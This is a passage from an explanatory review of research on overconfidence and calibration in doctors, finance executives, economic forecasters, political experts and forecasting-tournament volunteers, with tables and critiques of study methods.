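| Reduced blood flow to the heart, before a stress test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 5% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, after a positive stress test | 2–11% | 75% | 60% |
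| Urinary infection, before a urine culture | 0–1% | 25% | 20% |
| Urinary infection, after a positive culture | 0–8.3% | 77.5% | 90% |

The attending physicians were closer to the evidence in six of the eight rows but were still far off. Residents had been in practice for a median of 1.5 years and the other practitioners for 11 years, so about a decade more experience made little difference.

The errors could lead to unnecessary treatment. After a positive stress test, 78% of practitioners would treat the patient for heart disease, although the chance of disease was at most 11%. After a negative X-ray, 73% would still give antibiotics for pneumonia.

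Most of the error was already present in practitioners' estimates before the test. Morgan and colleagues also calculated the likelihood ratios implied by those estimates and the ones made after the test, meaning how many times more common practitioners took each result to be in people with the disease than in people without it. For urine cultures, the ratios matched the evidence. For a positive stress test, the implied ratio was 21, while the correct figure was between 2.0 and 2.7. For a negative mammogram, it was 1, so the typical practitioner didn't lower their estimate at all.

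A doctor can overestimate the chance of disease and still be underconfident. One who gives a healthy 45-year-old woman a 5% chance of breast cancer is only 95% sure that she doesn't have it, when about 99.7% would be right. A doctor who says 50% after a positive mammogram is also less certain than the evidence supports. By contrast, the 80% estimate for pneumonia is both too high and too certain. Many practitioners weren't used to thinking in probabilities, and one told the researchers that estimating them "isn't how you do medicine."

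### The cost of missing a case

Doctors may give high estimates of the chance of disease because missing a cancer is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) suggest that Morgan and colleagues' survey may have measured how inclined practitioners were to act.

Let d be the doctor's real estimate of the chance of disease, and let r be how many times worse it is to miss the disease than to treat someone who doesn't have it. Nixon and colleagues assume that the doctor weights the chance of disease by r, so the reported figure is

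Reported probability = r × d / (r × d + 1 − d)

If a doctor thinks the chance is 20% and missing the disease is 16 times worse (r = 16), the formula gives 3.2 / (3.2 + 0.8) = 80%. Working backward from the survey, Nixon and colleagues found that r would have to be 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for heart disease. They argue that these values are realistic. For pneumonia, they also calculated a ratio of 14.7 from an earlier study that asked doctors directly how they valued the possible outcomes (Heckerling, Tape and Wigton, 1992, *Relation of Physicians' Predicted Probabilities of Pneumonia to Their Utilities*).

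The close match for pneumonia is the best evidence for this explanation, but Nixon and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis that still needs a clinical test. For any overestimate, there is some value of r that would produce it, so the calculation can only show whether the required value is plausible.

The answers to another of Morgan and colleagues' questions are hard to explain this way. The question was about a test for an unnamed disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test detects every case but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, there would be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a person with a positive result has a 2% chance of having the disease. The median answer was 95%. For the harm of a missed case to explain that answer, r would have to be more than 900, so confusion about probability is a much more likely explanation.

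The explanation also predicts that doctors will overestimate the chance of every disease that is dangerous to miss. But in *Assessing Physicians' Estimates of the Probability of Coronary Artery Disease* (1992), doctors overestimated the chance of coronary disease in groups of patients where it was rare and underestimated it where it was common. This pattern could come from giving too little weight to the base rate, a habit Koehler and colleagues found in several professions, or from random noise in the estimates.

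Even if the harm of missing a disease explains some of the overestimates, doctors would make better decisions by keeping it out of their probability estimates. When r is 16, treatment is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 1 in 17, or about 6%. A doctor can therefore report a 20% chance of pneumonia and still treat the patient. If the doctor says 80% to allow for the danger of missing it, a colleague or patient may take that as the actual chance of disease and allow for the danger again.

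### Trying to improve calibration

Making doctors look for evidence against their first impression might reduce overconfidence. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students diagnosed 12 photographs of skin conditions and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. For each photograph, 33 students then listed the evidence for and against their diagnosis and each of two alternatives. The other 28 did a word search instead. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis.

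Students who reflected got 50% of their final diagnoses right, compared with 38% for those who did not. Part of that difference existed before anyone reflected, when the figures were 46% and 40%. Reflection did not significantly change students' confidence or the gap between their confidence and accuracy.

If the confidence ratings are read as percentages, the students were well calibrated on the six easier photographs and overconfident by 36 points on the six harder ones. Costa Filho and colleagues suggest that calibration depends on knowledge, but the pattern may just be the hard-easy effect again, because accuracy fell by 49 points between the two sets while confidence fell by only 12. They also sorted the photographs by how well these same students did on them, which exaggerates the difference between the sets.

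Feedback has had mixed results. In a trial by Nederhand and colleagues, doctors and students who saw the correct diagnoses for three cases were better calibrated on three new ones. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* that those cases were easy. Participants could have learned that they were usually right and rated their confidence high from then on, without getting better at judging whether each new diagnosis was right.

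Kuhn and colleagues therefore used harder cases. They randomly assigned 69 Dutch general-practice residents to diagnose 12 cases with or without seeing the correct answer after each one. Both groups diagnosed about 42% of the cases correctly. Residents who got feedback were slightly less overconfident on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Residents who received feedback were also significantly less confident about the cases they got right. Kuhn and colleagues call this greater underconfidence, but by that measure anyone less than fully confident in a correct answer is underconfident, even if they are perfectly calibrated. The effect on discrimination is more worrying. On a nine-point scale, residents without feedback were 1.2 points more confident when right than when wrong, compared with only 0.8 points for those with feedback. Seeing their mistakes may have made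 residents more cautious about all their diagnoses without helping them see which ones were doubtful.

In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) had medical interns diagnose 20 chest X-rays. One group got no feedback, another was told whether their diagnoses were right, and a third was given the correct diagnosis and an explanation of how to recognize it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

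| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Correct on the new X-rays | Confidence (0–10) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 | 0.12 |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 6.4 | 0.19 |

Staal and colleagues concluded that feedback improved calibration, which they measured with R². But R² measures how closely confidence rises and falls with accuracy, not whether the two are equal. If every intern were overconfident by exactly 30 points, R² would still be 1.

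Feedback did bring average confidence closer to accuracy, if a confidence rating of 5.7 out of 10 means 57%. Interns without feedback were overconfident by about eight points, and those with feedback were slightly underconfident. But accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points while confidence rose by only about six, much as among the untrained people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 study. The interns had become better at reading X-rays, and that alone could explain why their confidence was closer to their accuracy. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns also became better at judging their own accuracy. R² didn't improve on the difficult X-rays, although the test included only two of them.

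The best quarter of the interns were underconfident and the worst quarter were overconfident. But Staal and colleagues used the same ten X-rays to rank the interns and to measure their overconfidence, so some of this pattern is probably due to luck.

In all three feedback trials, participants learned about individual cases but were not shown how often they had been right at each level of confidence.

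## Investors, executives and economic forecasters

Financial forecasts are easy to check, whereas a diagnosis can be hard to verify. When someone predicts the stock market's return over the next year, anyone can look up the actual return once the year ends.

In markets, extra knowledge improves accuracy very little, and someone who knows a great deal about companies can still be almost unable to predict the returns on their shares. If public information clearly showed that share prices would rise next month, investors would buy now and prices would rise at once. Later price changes depend mostly on news that nobody has yet.

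People can be well calibrated about returns they can't predict. From 1950 to 2011, the one-year return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was below −13.4% a tenth of the time and above 28.8% another tenth. Someone with no forecasting ability could give those two figures as an 80% range every year and, if the future resembles the past, be right about 80% of the time.

### Chief financial officers

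For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed senior finance executives in the United States, mostly chief financial officers (CFOs), every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive forecast the return on the S&P 500 over the next year. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The two figures form an 80% range.

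| Surveys | Return below the range | Return inside the range | Return above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| June 2003 to November 2006, a calm period | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Quarters when investors expected less volatility than usual | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
| Quarters when investors expected more volatility than usual | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

The average range ran from −2.7% to 11.8%. That is 14.5 points wide, compared with 42.2 points for the historical range.

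The survey's 13,346 one-year forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because all the executives were predicting the same index and the surveys covered only about ten separate years, including the crash of 2008. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap between forecasts and got a standard error of 7.8 points, which still leaves the hit rate far below 80%. The widths of the ranges also point to overprecision, regardless of how the market performed that decade. In 58% of cases, the range implied less volatility than the market had shown in its calmest year in six decades.

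The executives widened their ranges when the market became riskier, mainly by lowering the bottom figure, but a typical rise in expected volatility added only 2.2 points to their width. This resembles the hard-easy effect in quizzes.

Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow ranges. Ben-David and colleagues asked executives to estimate, without a calculator, how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it annually. About half came within a year of the correct answer, 20, and those who did worse didn't give significantly narrower ranges. The executives' expected returns didn't detectably predict actual returns either, so their record didn't justify ranges so much narrower than the historical spread of returns.

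### After a miss

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2018 and followed individual executives over time. The executives forecast an average return of 5.0%, which matched the average actual return. But their 80% ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.5%, while the true figure was 17.1%. In the earlier interval model, that difference alone would lower the hit rate of an 80% range to about 32%. The actual hit rate was 31.5%, and it was 24% in the surveys since late 2011.

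Boutros and colleagues compared 4,643 pairs of ranges that the same executive gave a year apart. Executives whose first range missed the return had given ranges averaging 12.3 points wide, and they widened the next one by about 2 points. Those whose first range contained the return narrowed the next one by about 5.6 points.

Some of this could be regression to the mean. An executive is more likely to miss in a year when they happen to give an unusually narrow range, and their next range will probably be wider whether or not they learned anything. The real response to a miss may therefore be smaller than 2 points.

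Even if an executive widened their range by 2 points after every miss, they would need about 14 misses to get from 12.3 points to the historical width of about 41. But executives widened their ranges by 3 points after their first miss and had stopped widening them by their ninth. The quarter who were worst calibrated at the start learned least, widening their ranges by only 3% after a miss, compared with 24% for the best-calibrated quarter.

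Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model of rational learning from a bad starting point. Someone who starts out very sure that the market is calm will treat a crash as a freak event and change their mind only slightly. Each year makes their opinion firmer, so the next surprise changes it even less. Dawid's coherent forecaster, who has to blame a bad record on luck, is an extreme case of the same problem.

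The executives also got much less feedback than weather forecasters do. They see only one annual market return a year, and an executive who has forgotten last year's range won't know that the return fell outside it.

### Narrow ranges and company decisions

Executives also seem overprecise about their own businesses. In one survey, Ben-David and colleagues asked them for the expected return on their company's own investments that year, again with a low and a high figure. The ranges implied an average standard deviation of 5.3%. As a rough benchmark, the volatility of public companies' returns on invested capital was 36.5%. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the market tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects too.

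Ben-David and colleagues then compared executives' ranges with their companies' accounts. They scored each executive by how narrow their range was relative to other executives' ranges in the same quarter. Companies whose executives gave ranges one standard deviation narrower for ten-year returns invested an extra 0.6% of their assets a year, against an average of 8.7%. When executives' ranges for one-year returns were one standard deviation narrower, their companies' debt was 1.3 percentage points higher as a share of assets, against an average of 22.5%.

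These links are modest. One-year ranges had no significant link with investment, and ten-year ranges had no significant link with debt.

The direction of cause is also unclear, because companies that already invest and borrow heavily may hire confident executives. Ben-David and colleagues therefore looked at companies that changed CFOs. Investment rose more when the new CFO gave narrow ten-year ranges, by about 0.7 points per standard deviation. We would expect this if overprecision affects decisions, but a board that has already decided to expand may also choose a confident CFO to carry out the plan. Ben-David and colleagues don't claim to have shown that overprecision causes investment.

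### Currency professionals and business students

The CFO surveys had no comparison group. *Professional vs. amateur judgment accuracy* (Önkal, Yates and colleagues, 2003) compared 40 currency dealers and company forecasters in Turkey with 57 business students in Ankara. The students were well-informed amateurs, since they had studied finance and ordinary people in Turkey often traded currencies at the time. Everyone forecast ten exchange rates, five of them against the Turkish lira, one day and one week ahead. The table gives the median result for each group.

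| | Professionals, one day | Students, one day | Professionals, one week | Students, one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of single-figure forecasts | 0.30% | 0.40% | 0.90% | 1.00% |
| Correct about the direction of change | 73% | 64% | 74% | 70% |
| Overconfidence about direction | −2 points | 5 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| Hit rate of 90% ranges | 54% | 56% | 44% | 40% |
| Hit rate they expected | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

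The professionals made better single-figure forecasts than the students, but the two groups' ranges did not differ significantly in hit rate or width. McKenzie and colleagues found similar results with percentage questions, except that their experts also gave narrower ranges.

The professionals were better calibrated than the students when predicting the direction of one-day changes, almost entirely because they were right more often. Adding each group's overconfidence to its accuracy gives a confidence level of about 70% for both.

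Predicting the direction correctly may not have taken much skill. The scores Önkal and colleagues give for simple forecasting rules imply that rates rose in about 76% of the one-day cases. That would happen if the lira rates nearly always rose and the others rose half the time. Someone who always predicted a rise would have been right slightly more often than the typical professional.

Before they began, participants predicted how many of their 50 ranges would contain the actual rate (last row of the table). They were told to give ranges they were 90% sure of, but the typical participant expected only 50% to 60% to be right. The professionals' actual hit rates were not significantly below these expectations. So they seem to have known that their "90%" ranges would often miss, which fits Yaniv and Foster's idea that people trade accuracy for informativeness.

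### When knowledge makes forecasts worse

Professionals don't always make better point forecasts than novices. In *A systematic comparison of professional exchange rate forecasts* (2006), novices who saw only past values of the euro–dollar rate predicted it more accurately than professionals, who couldn't beat naive forecasts.

Frank Yates, Linda McDaniel and Eric Brown reported in 1991 that graduate students in finance were more overconfident than undergraduates when forecasting share prices and earnings. Önkal and colleagues describe research in which more experienced forecasters were less accurate at the same kind of task because their probabilities contained more noise.

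The Brier score shows how this can happen. If a share is equally likely to rise or fall and a forecaster gives probability p to a rise, the expected score is 0.25 + (p − 0.5)². A novice who admits to guessing and says 50% scores 0.25. A graduate student who has read the accounts and says 80% scores 0.34 on average. Knowledge gives people reasons to move away from 50%, which makes their expected score worse if those reasons don't predict returns.

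In 2004, Gustaf Törngren and Henry Montgomery asked stock market professionals and laypeople to pick which of two shares would do better over the next month. The professionals were more confident than the laypeople but picked the better share less often, and less than half the time. Bad luck may explain why they did worse than chance, because shares tend to move together and one unusual month can make many similar picks wrong at once. Their extra confidence is harder to attribute to luck, because they stated it before the results were known.

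*Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance* found that, among professional forecasters of the German stock market, the weaker ones tended to be overconfident. This suggests that better experts are also better calibrated, but the causation could run either way. Overconfidence could make forecasters less accurate by leading them to reject simple methods that would have worked better.

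### Auditors

Trained auditors did much better than executives or currency dealers. In a 1982 study by Lawrence Tomassini and colleagues, the ranges auditors gave with 98% confidence contained the true value 93% of the time. If errors are normally distributed, the auditors would have needed ranges about 1.3 times as wide to reach 98%, while the CFOs in the 2013 study would have needed ranges about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80%.

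Auditors get practice at estimating errors because their job is to judge how far a company's figures might be wrong. They also have strong reasons to avoid false certainty, because missing a serious misstatement can lead to a lawsuit. And company accounts are much easier to predict than share prices. The study can't separate these explanations from the effect of training, but it shows that finance professionals can give good ranges in some conditions.

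### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

Growth and inflation are more predictable than share prices. For the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks economists every quarter to divide 100% probability among possible ranges for each variable, such as inflation between 2.5% and 2.9%.

The Irish Times (2024) reports that Sandy Campbell and Don Moore's *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* examined 16,559 forecasts and found that the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% sure, they were right about two thirds of the time. There was little evidence of optimistic bias, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), so wishful thinking doesn't explain the overconfidence.

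Overall averages like these can hide differences between short-term and long-term forecasts. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), by Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined the two separately, using surveys from 1982 to 2022. Del Negro divided each squared forecast error by the variance implied by the forecaster's own probabilities. This ratio averages 1 for a well-calibrated forecaster.

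For forecasts between one and two years ahead, the ratio was between 2 and 4. A ratio of 4 means that errors are typically twice as large as the forecaster expects, so an 80% range would contain the outcome only about 48% of the time. The comparable ratio for the CFOs in Boutros and colleagues' study is almost 10. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below 1, so the economists were somewhat underconfident.

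These estimates are uncertain. For growth, the ratio was clearly above 1 only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead, and for long-term inflation forecasts the result could be due to chance.

The short-term underconfidence seems to conflict with Campbell and Moore's result, but the two measures treat small errors differently. Suppose an economist is nearly certain that inflation will be between 2.0% and 2.4%, and it turns out to be 2.5%. The forecast counts as a confident miss, although the error is tiny. This is a real calibration error, because the economist should have given more probability to the next range, but it would do little harm to a company using the forecast to plan its budget.

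Economists know much more about the near future than the distant future. By the fourth quarter, for example, much of the data for the year's growth has already come out. But knowing less doesn't have to mean worse calibration, as the American rain forecasts showed. The economists apparently didn't widen their ranges enough as they looked further ahead.

The economists also disagreed about how uncertain the future was. For the next year's growth, some consistently gave forecasts with a standard deviation below one percentage point, while others were often above two. In *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Del Negro reports that forecasters who expressed less uncertainty tended to be more accurate when forecasting less than a year ahead, but not when they looked further ahead.

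### Selection and incentives

Professionals may be overconfident because of who gets promoted, rather than because of their expertise. Ben-David and colleagues cite a model by Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor in which overconfident managers take large risks. The lucky ones reach the top, and companies fire the rest. Senior executives would then be overconfident even if experience had no effect on their judgment.

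If selection were the main explanation, we might expect executives at the largest companies to be the most overconfident. In the CFO survey they did slightly better, with a hit rate of 38% at companies with sales above $500 million and 34% at smaller ones. This is only a rough test, because a large company may also choose its executives more carefully. But the Turkish students' ranges were about as poor as the professionals', and no one had promoted the students for taking risks, so overprecision can occur without selection, even if selection could add to it.

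Success might also make people overconfident after they enter a profession. Ben-David and colleagues cite a study of German stock market forecasters who became more overconfident after successful forecasts. When returns depend mostly on luck, a run of good forecasts is weak evidence of skill, but forecasters may think it is stronger evidence than it is.

Incentives are another possible explanation. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) discusses research suggesting that professionals have reasons to make more extreme forecasts than they would if only accuracy mattered. An economist can become famous for being the only one to predict a recession, but attracts little attention for a correct forecast that everyone else also made.

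Such motives are hard to distinguish from sincere overconfidence. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* (Broer and Kohlhas) found that professional forecasters revise their forecasts too much, which fits both explanations. It proposes a model in which forecasters are too confident in their own information. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) also favors that explanation.

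A bold forecast does more for a forecaster's reputation when their name appears beside it. Mitchell and Pearce studied economists on a Wall Street Journal panel, which publishes their names with their forecasts. The Philadelphia survey publishes individual forecasts without names, and the CFO survey doesn't require executives to identify themselves. A forecaster who wants attention also needs an unusual central forecast rather than a narrow range around an ordinary one. The CFOs' central forecasts were reasonable on average, but their ranges were too narrow.

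The CFOs may not have tried very hard, since they gained nothing from an accurate answer. Careless guessing could have produced narrow ranges for both the market and their own projects, but it doesn't explain as easily why narrow ranges went with higher investment and debt. That link, though modest, is some evidence that the ranges reflected what the executives believed.

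## Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Executives and economists will give numbers when asked, but political experts more often say that a government "may well" fall or that war is "a real possibility", and no one can score forecasts like these. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting political forecasts that he could score. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, according to Collins.

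### Specialists and dilettantes

Each of Tetlock's questions had three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes, so seven points meant a probability of 70%. Tetlock then scored calibration and discrimination separately.

A forecaster who gives each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them always happens, but has no discrimination. The experts' forecasts were barely better overall than this forecaster's would be, so their miscalibration must have offset nearly all the benefit of their discrimination.

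The experts beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. But those with more years of experience did no better than those with fewer, and specialists did no better than experts forecasting outside their specialty, whom Tetlock called dilettantes. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the major finding was that "political experts are pretty seriously overconfident."

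*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) cites figures from the book showing that the experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. Their overconfidence was more than 20 points for long-term forecasts in their own fields, but only about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside their fields. Expertise may not explain all of that gap, because the distant future is harder to predict and people tend to be more overconfident on harder questions (the hard-easy effect).

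Tetlock's specialists were no more accurate at these forecasts than the dilettantes, so they were no more competent at them if competence means accuracy. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a doctorate and a long career don't bring calibration, but it can't show whether real forecasting skill would.

The experts did worse than a simple forecast that the recent past would continue, and much worse than statistical models, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. They could have made better forecasts with information that was already available, so their errors were not simply due to politics being unpredictable, as share prices nearly are.

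### Foxes and hedgehogs

The experts' style of thinking mattered more to their scores than their credentials did. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and use it to explain almost everything, while foxes know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes scored better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination.

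Foxes also forecast better inside their specialty than outside it, as we would expect of experts, but hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. These opposite effects could explain why specialists and dilettantes forecast about equally well overall.

According to CXO Advisory's review of the book, hedgehogs did especially badly when they made long-term forecasts in their own field. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that such an expert is "using the knowledge very selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions." For example, a hedgehog might believe that dictatorships collapse when their economies shrink. After studying one dictatorship for 20 years, they could list dozens of signs that it is about to fall, and might put the chance at 90%. If they knew little about the country, they would have fewer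 signs to point to and might say 60%. The extra knowledge makes the forecast more extreme without making it more likely to be right.

Hedgehogs were also slow to learn from surprises. Tetlock used the odds experts had stated beforehand to calculate how far they should have changed their minds after an unexpected outcome. Foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs about 19%. If a surprise should have lowered someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, although foxes did this less. Misremembering forecasts in this way limits how much people can learn from even clear feedback.

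These differences between foxes and hedgehogs are averages. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of research on what predicts forecasting skill, reports a moderate correlation of about 0.3 between thinking style and calibration in Tetlock's data. Among volunteers in a later forecasting tournament, thinking style had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.08), but that test was weak because answers to different items on the fox-hedgehog questionnaire were barely correlated with one another. Thinking style may also matter more among people who are paid for their opinions. In Tetlock's study, experts in more demand from the media, governments and businesses tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. Journalists may prefer confident guests, or attention may make experts more confident.

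Atanasov and Himmelstein also report that experts who were well calibrated in their specialty tended to be well calibrated outside it, with a correlation of 0.39. Calibration therefore seems to depend partly on the person, not only on their knowledge of the subject.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts had no reward for accuracy, no training in probability and little prompt feedback. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, later ran a tournament that provided some of each. Five university research groups competed to forecast world events. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree but didn't have to be experts on the questions. One question was whether Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, would leave office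 before 2012.

The volunteers received a fixed payment for taking part, and a leaderboard ranked them by Brier score. They could update a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to up to an hour of training, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. They also randomly assigned some volunteers to online teams, whose members shared information and criticized one another's reasoning but made their own forecasts.

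*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported on the first two years of the tournament. Training improved both calibration and discrimination in each year. Working in a team improved discrimination in each year and calibration in the second.

Moore and colleagues analyzed 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 people over three years. They took the outcome each person thought most likely and compared the probabilities people gave for those outcomes with how often they happened.

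| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training reduced overconfidence mostly by lowering people's confidence, while working in teams made people more accurate and slightly more confident. Even people who worked alone without training were only about four points overconfident, although the agency had deliberately chosen questions whose answers were hard to predict.

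The volunteers' confidence also rose at about the same rate as their accuracy as each question's closing date approached. Like the American rain forecasters, they allowed for the greater difficulty of forecasting further ahead. They did worst when they were certain. Forecasts of 100% came true only 84% of the time, less often than forecasts of 95%, which came true 90% of the time. Mellers and colleagues found that the problem was greatest in the first fifth of the time a question was open, when forecasts of 100% came true only about 70% of the time.

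The tournament's volunteers were overconfident by 2 points and Tetlock's experts by 12, but much of the difference may come from how far ahead they were forecasting rather than from taking part in the tournament. The tournament's questions were open for only 114 days on average, and Tetlock's experts were overconfident by only about 3 points when they made short-term forecasts outside their fields.

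### Calibrated from the start

Volunteers in their third year were no better calibrated than those in their first, even though volunteers saw their Brier scores throughout the tournament. Moore and colleagues point out that calibration was good from the outset. The results therefore fit the usual explanation, that people learn good calibration from feedback, less well than they seem to.

Perhaps people think more carefully when they know someone will score them. Participants also had to give a probability to every possible outcome, which forced them to consider how they might be wrong. Or the tournament may have attracted unusually careful people, since joining required about two hours of tests. Everyone in the study faced all three conditions, so the data can't separate their effects.

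Feedback may still have helped people keep what they learned in training. The benefits of training lasted the whole year, whereas in earlier experiments they had faded.

The volunteers also rated their own expertise on each question, but those who rated it highly were not noticeably more accurate or better calibrated than those who rated it low. In the second year, the volunteers compared themselves with others answering the same question, and on average they ranked themselves too low. So they were slightly overconfident about their forecasts but underestimated their relative expertise, the same combination that Moore and Healy describe on hard tasks.

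### Superforecasters

At the end of the first year, Mellers and colleagues took the best 2% of forecasters, five from each of 12 experimental conditions, and put these 60 people, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams. In the second year, the superforecasters were better calibrated and discriminated better than trained forecasters in ordinary teams. Mellers and colleagues attribute the superforecasters' accuracy largely to discrimination.

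This doesn't show that knowledge produces calibration, because the researchers chose the superforecasters by Brier score. Among the four hypothetical forecasters in the first section, B and C differ only in calibration, but a tournament that selected everyone who scored below 0.18 as its elite would take C (0.16) and reject B (0.20). That elite would be well calibrated even if knowledge and calibration were unrelated. The superforecasters' second year does show that good calibration can last and carry over to new questions.

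The superforecasters were also generalists. In the second year they each answered 95 questions on average, across many countries and subjects, so whatever skill they had was in forecasting rather than deep knowledge of one field.

Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the top 2% of forecasters scored worse in their second year, though we would expect a decline because some of them must have been lucky in the first. Among forecasters in the project generally, the correlation between one season's ranking and the next was only about 0.4, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein. Something about the elite teams probably offset the expected decline.

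Effort is one possible explanation for superforecasters' accuracy. They made 7.8 forecasts per question on average, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. But frequent updating can't be the whole explanation, because superforecasters were already ahead in the first week of a question. That week they scored 0.25 on the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, compared with 0.40 for trained forecasters in ordinary teams. In the last week, the scores were 0.07 and 0.16.

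The researchers moved all 60 top forecasters into elite teams, leaving none in ordinary teams for comparison, so they could not measure the effect of the elite teams. A later paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), attributes superforecasters' performance to a mixture of ability and thinking style, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and a better environment. It concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created."

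### Does knowing about politics help?

Atanasov and Himmelstein examined 515 people in the project who forecast alone. They randomly split each person's questions in half to compare a measure taken on one half with accuracy on the other. The table gives the size of each correlation. The quiz, the reasoning tests and education don't depend on the split.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
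| Discrimination on the other half | 0.57 |
| Calibration on the other half | 0.36 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge quiz | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Knowing facts about politics helped forecasters only a little, and less than abstract reasoning ability did, perhaps because volunteers could look up whatever they needed. Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe a study in which doctors who worked on a clinical trial predicted its result no better than independent observers did. In two groups of forecasters from another tournament, people who were overconfident on a political knowledge quiz made slightly worse forecasts, with correlations of about 0.15.

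The correlation of 0.36 comes close to showing whether better forecasters are better calibrated, and splitting the questions keeps luck from affecting both measures. But accuracy here means the Brier score, which already includes calibration. Forecasters who were well calibrated on one half of the questions tended to be well calibrated on the other, and that alone would produce part of the correlation. A cleaner test would compare discrimination on one half with calibration on the other.

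Forecasters whose first estimates were closer to 0% or 100% tended to be better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and they were not clearly worse calibrated. In this group, more confident forecasters generally knew slightly more.

### Nearly 2,000 security officials

Among professionals who had never had their probability estimates scored, bolder estimates tended to be less accurate. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partner countries. They were studying at four institutions, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. In most classes over 90% took part, so the results depend little on who chose to answer.

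The officials made 63,130 judgments. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned facts, and the rest were forecasts.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

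The average Brier score was 0.280 on the 0-to-1 scale, and 68% of officials scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. About one in six did worse than someone picking probabilities at random would be expected to. Friedman calculates that 96% would have improved their scores by being less certain about every judgment. The most certain officials tended to have the worst scores.

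Friedman argues that the officials had real knowledge and that overconfidence canceled it out. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but his figures imply that they knew little about these questions. The Brier penalty for saying 90% when 57% of statements are true averages 0.35. Replacing each 90% with a calibrated 57% would lower the penalty to 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

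### Officials and the public

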